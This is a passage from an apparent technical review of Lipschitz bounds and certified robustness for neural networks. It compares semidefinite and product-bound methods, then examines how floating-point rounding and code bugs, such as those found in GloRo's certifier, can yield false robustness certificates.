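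A set of multipliers satisfies the large inequality exactly when it satisfies all the small ones, so the splitting itself doesn't loosen the bound. The bound loosens because the method fixes each layer's T before considering the whole of the remaining network. ECLipsE chooses T with a small semidefinite program that considers only the next layer's weights. A second version, ECLipsE-Fast, needs no solver because it sets T = I/s, where s is the largest eigenvalue of WM⁻¹W'. Its computation grows only as nm³.

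Xu and Sivaranjani tested ECLipsE and ECLipsE-Fast on random networks with 80 neurons per layer and a time limit of 15 minutes. LipSDP-Neuron failed at 30 layers and LipSDP-Layer at 50, while both ECLipsE methods handled 100 layers, and their running time grew linearly with depth. Where the LipSDP methods finished, the ECLipsE bounds were very close to theirs. ECLipsE is still slow on wide networks. With 50 layers, it exceeded a 30-minute limit at 300 neurons per layer, whereas ECLipsE-Fast took 15.6 seconds at 1,000.

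Changing the formula for T in ECLipsE-Fast can tighten its bound. Usman Syed and Bin Hu, in *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks*, multiply the formula by a number c between 0 and 2. For σ(2x) − σ(x), the original formula (c = 1) gives a bound of 2.35, and c = 1.5 gives 2.08. They also tried formulas that replace the eigenvalue with row sums, as the almost-orthogonal layer does, and one that treats the diagonal of WM⁻¹W' separately.

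| Network | ECLipsE-Fast | Best new formula |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 100 neurons per layer | 18.79 | 17.32 |
| MNIST, 200 neurons per layer | 19.66 | 19.04 |
| MNIST, 300 neurons per layer | 19.50 | 18.44 |
| MNIST, 400 neurons per layer | 19.92 | 18.92 |
| Random, 50 layers of 100 | 39.53 | 37.43 |
| Random, 100 layers of 100 | 74.57 | 67.64 |

The improvements are between 3% and 9%. The formula with the separate diagonal was best on the MNIST networks, and plain row sums were best on the random ones. Row sums did worse than ECLipsE-Fast on three of the four MNIST networks. All the formulas give valid bounds, so a user can compute them all and keep the smallest.

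LipDiff keeps the large problem but solves it differently. In *On the Scalability and Memory Efficiency of Semidefinite Programs*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024) replace the matrix inequality with a penalty in the objective. The inequality requires a matrix to have no positive eigenvalues. The penalty is a constant ρ times the matrix's largest eigenvalue when that eigenvalue is positive, and zero otherwise.

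The penalty ρ is hard to choose because, if it is too small, the solver could lower the bound by violating the inequality. The slope restrictions provide a safe value. When the input changes by at most 1, the output of a neuron in the first hidden layer changes by at most the length of its row of weights. Similar limits hold in later layers, and together they cap how much a violation of a given size could lower the bound. With ρ set to this cap, the penalized problem has the same minimum as LipSDP.

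Gradient methods can now search for the bound. They only need to multiply the matrix by vectors, which takes little memory because most of the matrix's entries are zero. The search can start from the product bound and stop at any time.

Reports differ on how well LipDiff works. Wang, Hu and colleagues applied it to ImageNet networks. Ul Abdeen and colleagues later did the same, but found that LipDiff took far more time and memory than their own method. When Xu and Sivaranjani ran LipDiff on random networks with 50 layers, it returned values 10,000 to a million times the product bound. These values are useless, since the product bound is far tighter. For deep fully connected networks, the evidence is better for the layer-by-layer methods. In a 2026 review, Wang, Seiler and colleagues also describe ECLipsE's bounds as nearly as tight as LipSDP's.

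### The case for the product bound

Kuang and colleagues question whether training needs semidefinite constraints. They argue that the product bound is loose mainly because ordinary training does nothing to tighten it. Adding a penalty on the bound to the loss can steer training toward weights that compute nearly the same function with a smaller product.

Rescaling the hidden neurons, as in the earlier two-neuron example, removes part of the looseness without retraining. It changes a ReLU network's spectral norms but not its function. Kuang and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of 100 neurons on MNIST and got a product bound of 26.78. Searching for the best rescaling lowered the bound to 21.94 in 31 seconds, while ECLipsE reached 17.88 in 4 minutes and 46 seconds. Rescaling therefore achieved 54% of ECLipsE's improvement in about a ninth of the time. Kuang and colleagues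 report that the remaining gap almost vanishes for networks trained with an adaptive optimiser.

The timing comparison overstates the advantage of rescaling. Kuang and colleagues ran ECLipsE with a strict error tolerance of 10⁻⁹, which slows the solver, and they didn't include ECLipsE-Fast. On other hardware, ECLipsE-Fast took only 15.5 seconds for a network with 50 layers of 1,000 neurons.

For deep linear networks, they prove that penalising the product is enough. Suppose that several square matrices multiply to the identity, whose Lipschitz constant is 1. The product of their spectral norms is then at its minimum, also 1, exactly when each matrix stretches all directions equally. Minimising the product bound thus removes all the looseness. ReLU networks are different, because a ReLU that is off discards part of the signal. Kuang and colleagues therefore replace ReLU with an activation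 function that turns each number v into two,

(r cos(v/r), r sin(v/r)),

where r is a positive number learned in training. This is the point reached by walking a distance v around a circle of radius r. A small change in v moves the point by almost the same distance, wherever it is on the circle, so no neuron is ever dead. For larger changes, the straight line between two points on the circle is never longer than the arc, so the activation function is non-expansive.

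Using both cos x and sin x also makes hidden biases unnecessary, since sin(x + b) = sin b cos x + cos b sin x. Two sine neurons with equal nonzero weights cancel if they are half a period apart, but the product bound for the pair stays positive. When the same function is written in terms of cos x and sin x, both output weights are zero, so the product bound is zero too.

The training loss includes μ times the product bound. Every 200 steps, the method multiplies μ by the ratio of the current bound to the target, so μ grows while the bound is above the target. The bound moves around the target instead of staying below it, and one final classifier had a bound of 77.60 for a target of 77.43. A Sandwich network would have kept its bound within the target at every step.

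The table gives the training loss on MNIST in millionths, for six of the ten targets tested. Lower is better.

| Target bound | Sandwich | Almost-orthogonal | Convex potential | SLL | ReLU, penalised product | Cosine-sine, penalised product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 440 | 16,600 | 305 | 395 | 3,300 | 548 |
| 12.9 | 136 | 9,520 | 98.2 | 131 | 1,100 | 148 |
| 16.7 | 41.7 | 4,600 | 31.6 | 48.0 | 322 | 36.6 |
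| 21.5 | 9.85 | 2,100 | 12.5 | 26.4 | 83.9 | 8.97 |
| 46.4 | 0.802 | 82.8 | 3.60 | 6.74 | 0.928 | 0.207 |
| 100 | 0.0209 | 5.51 | 0.293 | 2.35 | 0.0152 | 0.0084 |

The cosine-sine network had the lowest loss at the seven targets from 21.5 upwards, and convex potential layers had the lowest loss at 10, 12.9 and 16.7. The Sandwich network and the SLL also beat the cosine-sine network at the two tightest targets. The penalty alone wasn't enough to keep the loss low at tight targets, since the ReLU network with the same penalty had six times the cosine-sine network's loss at a target of 10.

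Kuang and colleagues wanted to know how well each method can fit the data under a given bound, and training loss measures that. A lower training loss doesn't necessarily mean a better classifier. Test accuracy was between 98.05% and 98.79% for every method and target, so the large differences in loss had little visible effect on new images.

By a rough conversion, the convex potential layers have the larger certified radius at tight targets. When one rival class dominates, a cross-entropy of ℓ corresponds to a margin of about −ln ℓ. At a target Lipschitz bound of 10, the typical radius is then 0.57 for the convex potential layers and 0.53 for the cosine-sine network. At a target of 100, the cosine-sine network does better, but its radius is only 0.13. The margin roughly doubles between the two targets while the bound grows tenfold, so the tight targets matter most for robustness.

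The second experiment used autoencoders, which compress an image to d numbers and then reconstruct it. The map from image to reconstruction had to be non-expansive in a norm learned separately for each network. Principal component analysis (PCA) is the best linear method for this task. The table shows the mean squared error per pixel on the training images, in thousandths.

| d | PCA | Sandwich | Almost-orthogonal | Convex potential and SLL (same values) | ReLU, penalised product | Cosine-sine, penalised product |
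|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 37.87 | 42.01 | 38.85 | 37.87 | 37.87 | 33.37 |
| 16 | 27.29 | 30.49 | 28.61 | 27.30 | 28.29 | 22.66 |
| 32 | 17.24 | 19.10 | 20.18 | 17.25 | 19.09 | 13.28 |
| 64 | 9.29 | 12.02 | 10.11 | 9.29 | 10.61 | 7.03 |
| 128 | 4.29 | 7.77 | 5.11 | 4.27 | 6.02 | 3.38 |

The cosine-sine network's error is 12% to 24% below PCA's, and no other method does noticeably better than PCA. The design of the networks explains most of this difference, which Kuang and colleagues count as a success for their approach. The other networks end in a linear map from d numbers to the 784 pixels, so all their reconstructions lie in a flat d-dimensional set. PCA finds the best such set, so these networks couldn't have beaten it even without a Lipschitz constraint. (The 4.27 at d = 128 could fall below PCA's error because the experiment computed PCA only approximately.) The cosine-sine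 activation doubles the number of values, so that network's last linear map starts from 2d numbers. A fair test would give the other networks an equally wide last layer.

The learned norm also weakens the guarantee. Kuang and colleagues didn't limit the factor by which it could differ from the Euclidean norm, and they point out that the bound in the Euclidean norm may be larger by that factor.

The experiments still support the narrower claim that, with a suitable activation function, a penalty on the product bound can compete with semidefinite constraints on small networks. The orthogonal networks that lead in certified accuracy on larger images provide similar evidence, because their certificates also use the product bound. Some engineers also use the product bound for its simplicity. Alsmeier and colleagues train their neural controllers by scaling the weights back after each step until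 the product of the norms meets its limit. For a ReLU network that is already trained, the semidefinite methods still give tighter bounds.

### Why ReLU and norm limits don't mix

Requiring every weight matrix to have spectral norm at most 1 limits what a ReLU network can represent, as the absolute value |x| shows. This function has Lipschitz constant 1 and equals σ(x) + σ(−x), where σ is the ReLU. But both weight matrices in this formula have norm √2, which exceeds the limit, and the product of their norms gives a Lipschitz bound of 2.

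No other choice of weights lets the network represent the absolute value. With one hidden layer, the network's slope is W₂SW₁, where S contains the slopes of the neurons. The entries of S change by at most 1 between any two inputs, so the network's slope changes by at most ‖W₂‖‖W₁‖, which is at most 1. The slope of |x| changes by 2, from −1 to 1. The closest the network can get with equal and opposite slopes on the two sides is |x|/2.

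Adding layers doesn't remove the problem. Cem Anil, James Lucas and Roger Grosse proved in 2019 that if such a network has a gradient of length 1 almost everywhere, it must be linear. Later layers can't compensate for a slope below 1 in an earlier layer, so every neuron that carries part of the signal must have slope 1. A neuron with slope 1 at all its inputs is linear, so the whole network is linear.

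A semidefinite constraint doesn't have this defect. The slope of σ(x) + σ(−x) is s₁ − s₂, which lies between −1 and 1 when both neurons' slopes lie between 0 and 1. LipSDP certifies the bound 1 with both multipliers equal to 1, through the identity

d² − (h₁ + h₂)² = 2h₁(d − h₁) + 2h₂(−d − h₂) + (d − h₁ + h₂)².

The slope restriction makes the first two terms on the right nonnegative, and the third is a square, so the left side is never negative. A Sandwich network can therefore represent |x| exactly with a bound of 1, while a ReLU network with a product bound of 1 can't.

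### Sorting instead of switching off

Anil and colleagues solved the problem for norm-limited networks with an activation function that sorts numbers instead of setting some of them to zero. One version, MaxMin, takes neurons in pairs and puts the larger value of each pair first. Sorting only rearranges a vector's entries, so it preserves the vector's length.

A MaxMin network can compute the absolute value without any weight matrix of norm above 1. The first layer turns x into (x, −x)/√2, sorting gives (|x|, −|x|)/√2, and the output weights (1, −1)/√2 return |x|. Anil and colleagues also proved that networks with sorting activations can approximate every 1-Lipschitz function with one output on a bounded region. Their proof limits the hidden layers in a different norm, which measures a vector by its largest absolute entry.

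LipSDP in its original form can't handle sorting, because a sorted output may change when the corresponding input doesn't. If the pair (3, 2) becomes (3, 5), the first input stays at 3, but the first output rises from 3 to 5. No finite slope interval describes this. Pauli, Havens and colleagues therefore extended LipSDP in 2024 with two facts about each group as a whole. For a pair with input differences z₁ and z₂ and output differences h₁ and h₂, they are

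h₁² + h₂² ≤ z₁² + z₂² and h₁ + h₂ = z₁ + z₂.

The inequality holds because sorting is non-expansive, and it gets a non-negative multiplier, as before. The equation is the sum rule mentioned earlier. Because its two sides are equal, squares and products built from it can have multipliers of either sign.

The equation can make the bound much tighter. Suppose a network turns x into (x, −x), sorts the pair and adds the results. Its output is always zero, but the product bound is 2. The sum rule gives h₁ + h₂ = d − d = 0, so the extended method can prove that the output never changes. Vahedi Noori and colleagues have since derived complete sets of quadratic constraints for MaxMin and for Householder activations, which reflect a group of values when it lies on one side of a plane.

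### What residual ReLU networks can approximate

A network can also keep ReLU and use skip connections. The convex potential layer and the SLL have the form x − 2WD⁻¹σ(W'x + b), which can compute −|x| with one neuron. In 2025, Davide Murari, Takashi Furuya and Carola-Bibiane Schönlieb proved that residual ReLU networks of this type can approximate any 1-Lipschitz function with one output as closely as desired on a bounded region, if their width and depth can grow. The width can stay fixed if norm-limited linear maps separate the residual layers.

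A single neuron shows why the skip connection helps. Let p and q be two vectors of length 1, so that p'x and q'x are linear functions with slope 1. Set W to the single column q − p, D to ‖q − p‖² and b to zero. Where q'x is larger than p'x, the layer reflects x in the plane on which the two functions are equal. Elsewhere it leaves x alone. Multiplying the result by p' gives

p'x + σ(q'x − p'x),

which is the larger of p'x and q'x. The layer has folded the space without shrinking any small difference, whereas a plain ReLU layer would have had to discard part of the signal. With p = (1, 0) and q = (0, 1), the fold swaps the two coordinates whenever the second is larger, so it sorts them exactly as MaxMin does.

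Maxima and minima of linear functions with slope at most 1 can approximate any 1-Lipschitz function on a bounded region. This follows from a version of the Stone–Weierstrass theorem, which both the 2019 and 2025 proofs use. Combining many such functions in one network while keeping the network's Lipschitz bound at 1 is difficult, because computing even two of them side by side can give a pair of outputs with Lipschitz constant √2.

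The theorem covers functions with one output, such as the score of a two-class classifier or the discriminator in a generative adversarial network. A classifier with many classes needs several scores under a joint bound, and the theorem doesn't show that residual networks can approximate every such map. The theorem also shows only that suitable weights exist, and training may not find them. Kuang and colleagues don't prove a comparable theorem for their cosine-sine networks. With unrestricted weights, these networks can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region, but it is unknown how much of that ability remains when the product bound must stay below a fixed value.

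## Whether the guarantee holds for the program that runs

The theorems so far assume real numbers and matrix inequalities that hold exactly. A computer rounds almost every result, and its iterative methods stop before they reach the exact answer. These errors can make a computed Lipschitz bound too low or make the network's actual outputs differ from the ones in the theorem, so a certificate can be false even though the theorem behind it is correct.

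### Power iteration and Gram iteration

Programs often estimate the spectral norm of a matrix W by power iteration. They start with a random vector v and repeatedly replace it with W'Wv, rescaled to length 1. The direction that W stretches most comes to dominate v, so ‖Wv‖ approaches the spectral norm. W stretches no vector of length 1 by more than its spectral norm, so the estimate approaches the true value from below. If the program stops early, its Lipschitz bound is too low and its certified radius is too large.

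For example, let W be diagonal with entries 1 and 0.9, and let v start with equal components in both directions. After five steps the estimated norm is 0.99, 1% too low. For ten such layers, the estimated product bound is about 0.90 instead of 1. If an image has a margin of 0.7, the program reports a certified radius of 0.549, but the true product bound guarantees only 0.495. The same error can make a network look like a contraction. If ten layers each have an estimated norm of 0.995 and a true norm 1% higher, the product appears to be 0.95 but is about 1.05.

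A loose bound can still hold despite such errors, because the network's true sensitivity is far below it. Networks with tight bounds, such as the Sandwich networks that fitted a square wave, don't have this margin.

Gram iteration approaches the spectral norm from above. It starts from the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. That sum equals the sum of the squared singular values, so the Frobenius norm is never below the largest singular value, which is the spectral norm. Replacing W with W'W squares every singular value, which makes the largest more dominant. After k replacements, the 2ᵏ-th root of the new matrix's Frobenius norm is a tighter upper bound on the original spectral norm. For the matrix above, the bounds after zero to four replacements are 1.345, 1.134, 1.046, 1.011 and 1.001. With four replacements in each of ten layers, the certified radius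 is about 1% too small, instead of 11% too large.

In a test reported in *Efficient Bound of Lipschitz Constant for Convolutional Layers by Gram Iteration* (Delattre, Barthélemy and colleagues, 2023), Gram iteration converged in fewer than 12 steps, while power iteration had not converged after 2,000. But each Gram step takes more computation because it multiplies matrices together instead of a matrix and a vector. The program also has to rescale the matrices to avoid numbers too large to store. *Spectral Norm of Convolutional Layers with Circular and Zero Paddings* (2024), which extends the method to other matrix norms, stresses that the program must undo this rescaling at the end to keep a true upper bound.

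### Three errors in GloRo's code

The published code for GloRo, the training method with an abstain class, uses power iteration. Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, found three further errors in the code that an attacker could exploit.

One was in the rescaling step. To avoid dividing by zero, the code added 10⁻⁹ to the vector's length before dividing by it. If a layer has small weights, W'Wv can be much shorter than 10⁻⁹, so the division no longer restores it to length 1 and the vector keeps shrinking. For a layer with the single weight 10⁻⁵, the code's estimate of the norm was about 6% too low. (A small constant with the same purpose also broke the original SLL code.)

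To show how much damage this could do, Tobler and colleagues trained an ordinary MNIST network with 98.45% accuracy, then repeatedly halved the weights in its second-to-last layer and doubled those in its last. These changes cancel, so the network was no more robust than before, but the code's Lipschitz bounds became far too small. The code reported that 98.42% of the 10,000 test images were both correctly classified and robust at radius 1.58. Tobler and colleagues found adversarial examples within that radius for 8,682 of the certified images.

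The code also mishandled ties. When computing the abstain score, it left out every class whose score equalled the top score, instead of only the top class. If all the scores were equal, no class remained and the abstain score became minus infinity. The code then certified the answer at every radius, even though such an input lies exactly on a decision boundary. A gradient search found such inputs for networks trained on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Fashion MNIST, a set of clothing images.

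The third error came from rounding. With weights of about 10⁻³⁸, the code computed Lipschitz bounds of zero and certified everything. More precise arithmetic would have prevented this error but not the other two, which were programming mistakes.

### A certifier with a proof

Tobler and colleagues wrote a replacement program in Dafny, a programming language with a tool that checks proofs about the code. They proved that if the program certifies an output at radius ε, no input change within that radius can alter the predicted class, provided the network itself runs in exact arithmetic. The proof takes a few standard facts about norms as axioms.

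The program computes with exact fractions. It bounds each layer's norm by Gram iteration, cuts the numbers to 16 decimal places after each step to keep them manageable, and adds a bound on the resulting error. It then uses these norms to certify the top score's lead over each of the other scores separately.

On an MNIST network trained with GloRo, the verified program certified 95.74% of the test images at radius 0.3, almost the same as the original code's 95.76%. Certifying an output took about 8 milliseconds. Computing the norms took 17 minutes for the MNIST network and 19 hours for a CIFAR-10 network, but the program does this only once per network.

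### Approximate solvers and rounded weights

A semidefinite solver can return multipliers and a bound that slightly violate the matrix inequality. The result is easy to repair. Suppose that the LipSDP matrix for one hidden layer has a smallest eigenvalue of −δ instead of zero or more. The argument from slope restrictions then gives

‖W₂h‖² ≤ L²‖d‖² + δ(‖d‖² + ‖h‖²).

Since ‖h‖ is at most ‖W₁‖‖d‖, a valid Lipschitz bound is

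√(L² + δ(1 + ‖W₁‖²)).

The function σ(2x) − σ(x − 10) has Lipschitz constant 2. Suppose the solver returns the multipliers 1 and 2 but L² = 3.999. The smallest eigenvalue is then about −0.0002. Since ‖W₁‖² is 5, the corrected L² is 4.0002, which raises the bound from slightly below 2 to slightly above it.

The correction requires a reliable value for δ. By Weyl's inequality, adding an error matrix E to a symmetric matrix changes each eigenvalue by at most ‖E‖. A program can therefore compute the smallest eigenvalue approximately and subtract a bound on the error, as the Dafny program does with its truncated matrices.

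Rounding the weights after training can also break a constraint. Rounding to the common 16-bit format changes a number by at most about 1/2,048 of its size. An orthogonal 1,000 × 1,000 matrix has a Frobenius norm of about 31.6, so rounding could raise its spectral norm from 1 to as much as 1.015. Over ten such layers, the product bound could rise by 17%. The actual increase is usually much smaller because the rounding errors rarely all add up.

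Training can leave slack for rounding by capping every spectral norm at 0.98, which keeps the norms of the rounded matrices below 1. But ten such layers have a product bound of only 0.82, so the network can't be as sensitive to its input as its certificate allows. Computing an upper bound on the norms of the rounded weights avoids this loss.

### Attacks that exploit rounding

Even a correct Lipschitz bound doesn't account for rounding when the network runs. The attack in *Getting a-Round Guarantees* (Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein, 2022) moves an image towards the decision boundary by almost exactly its certified radius, then tries many neighbouring floating-point numbers. It succeeded about half the time against random linear classifiers, for which a formula gives the exact radius. That rate was partly due to rounding in the measured length of the change. With a guaranteed upper bound on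 that length, the success rate was about 5%.

Jin and colleagues also tested a solver-based verifier on an MNIST network with 100 hidden neurons. Of the 9,671 images for which they had adversarial examples, the verifier wrongly certified 1,531 at a radius that included the example. Subtracting a small constant from every radius isn't a safe fix, because rounding errors depend on the network and the input. In one linear classifier built to magnify them, the error in the radius reached about 1,000. Interval arithmetic, which replaces each number with a lower and an upper limit, stopped all the attacks on random linear classifiers.

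*Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) used rounding errors to make verifiers' robustness guarantees fail on MNIST and CIFAR-10. Lipschitz certificates can fail too, even though their bounds usually overstate the network's sensitivity. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) tested the verified Dafny certifier and found false certificates for all three of the paper's image networks. In 32-bit arithmetic, these false certificates had radii of at most about 0.000002. At the usual radii, a search found no false certificates for test images.

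An attacker who controls the weights can use rounding errors to produce false certificates. Murray added a million to every neuron in the last hidden layer of the MNIST network and cancelled the effect in the output layer. In exact arithmetic, this hardly changes the network. But 32-bit floating-point numbers near a million are 0.0625 apart, so rounding removes smaller differences between activations. The network still had 98.33% accuracy, and the certifier classed 9,549 test images as robust at radius 0.3. For 24 of these, Murray found an image within the radius that the network classified differently. Similar changes produced 204 false certificates on Fashion MNIST and 370 on CIFAR-10.

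The order of additions also affects the result. In 64-bit floating-point arithmetic that rounds down, evaluating 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ from left to right gives 0, but subtracting before adding the 1 gives 1. Parallel hardware may change the order from run to run. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, built networks that detect the order or precision of the arithmetic and misbehave only in a chosen environment. None of the verifiers they tested detected this behaviour.

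### The cost of allowing for rounding

Rounded execution has no Lipschitz bound, because two inputs that are extremely close can round to different outputs. Murray therefore keeps the bound for the exact network and adds a separate limit on rounding errors. The top score's lead must exceed

Lε + E₀ + E₁,

where L is the Lipschitz bound for the gap between the two scores, E₀ limits the rounding error in that gap for the original image, and E₁ does so for every image within ε.

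The program computes these limits layer by layer. Each layer multiplies the error from earlier layers by about its spectral norm and adds new error, which grows with the number of inputs and the size of the weights and activations. A separate check ensures that no number becomes too large to store. The limits hold for any order of additions within a layer, but only if every operation follows the standard rounding rules.

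The table shows the share of test images certified. The last column uses an extra 64-bit run of the network to measure some of the errors instead of assuming their worst-case values. EMNIST contains handwritten letters and digits.

| Data | Radius | Ignoring rounding | Allowing for 32-bit rounding | With 64-bit measurements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 95.74% | 95.50% | 95.65% |
| Fashion MNIST | 0.25 | 83.65% | 82.16% | 82.98% |
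| EMNIST, 62 classes | 0.3 | 86.17% | 85.01% | 85.66% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.141 | 46.12% | 18.90% | 32.95% |

The CIFAR-10 and EMNIST networks have the same hidden layers, so size doesn't explain the difference between them. Rounding errors grow with the norm of the input vector, while the allowance Lε grows with the radius ε. That norm is about 207 times the radius on CIFAR-10 and 35 times on EMNIST.

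Murray's program rejected all the known false certificates. It runs Gram iteration in 64-bit arithmetic and adds a proven bound on the rounding error, so computing the CIFAR-10 norms took 19.5 seconds and each image took a few milliseconds. A proof assistant checked the theory but not the program. The program handles only fully connected ReLU networks, and the theory doesn't yet cover rounding in skip connections, which the SLL and the convex potential layer use.

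### Fixed points in rounded arithmetic

Rounding also changes what Banach's theorem guarantees for a program. Suppose that f has contraction factor ρ and that rounding moves each result by at most η. The distance to the exact fixed point x* after k steps is then at most

ρᵏ‖x₀ − x*‖ + η/(1 − ρ).

The iterates reach a small neighbourhood of x*, but they may never reach x*. For example, the only fixed point of 0.9x + 1 is 10, but if the program rounds to two decimals, 9.96 and 10.04 are also fixed points. Here η is 0.005, so the formula allows a final error of up to 0.05.

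The usual stopping test can miss this error. At 9.96 the last step has length zero, so the earlier formula would put the distance to the limit at zero. The corrected bound is (ρs + η)/(1 − ρ), where s is the length of the last step and η is the rounding error of a single step. Rounding errors are magnified most when the contraction is slow. With the factor of 0.99975 from the audio circuits, the final error could be 4,000 times η. Murray doesn't cover iterations, but the same layer-by-layer calculation could give η for one pass through a network.

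### Low-precision training of very large networks

LipNeXt, which has up to two billion parameters, uses low-precision training to save time. Its certificates assume that the weight matrices are orthogonal, so deviations from orthogonality affect the Lipschitz bound.

Hu and colleagues save computation by approximating the matrix exponential exp(A) in the orthogonal update described earlier. They use I + A + A²/2 when the Frobenius norm of A is below 0.05, and add further terms for larger A. When exp(A) rotates a plane by an angle θ, the short formula also stretches it by a factor of √(1 + θ⁴/4). Below the 0.05 limit, the stretch is less than 0.00002% per step, but 10,000 steps that all stretched the same direction could raise the norm by about 0.2%. Hu and colleagues therefore use a singular value decomposition to replace each matrix with the nearest orthogonal one at the end of every epoch.

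Rounding can matter more than this approximation. Storing a weight in a 16-bit format can change it by about 0.05%, so storing the matrices that way after the last correction would make them slightly non-orthogonal again. Brau and colleagues warn that whether LipNeXt's bound is valid depends on the arithmetic used throughout the process. The certificate, though, depends only on the final weights, so an upper bound on their norms, computed in higher precision, would account for all the errors made during training.

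A network that runs in low precision is harder to certify. In 16-bit arithmetic, Murray's method certified no images. The worst-case error in a sum grows with the number of terms, and with the 3,072 inputs of a CIFAR-10 image it can exceed the combined size of all the terms. Many processors multiply 16-bit numbers but add the results in 32 bits, which reduces the error, and Murray suggests extending the theory to this case. Until then, a user who needs a proof can train in 16 bits and run the finished network in 32, although it will run more slowly and use more memory.
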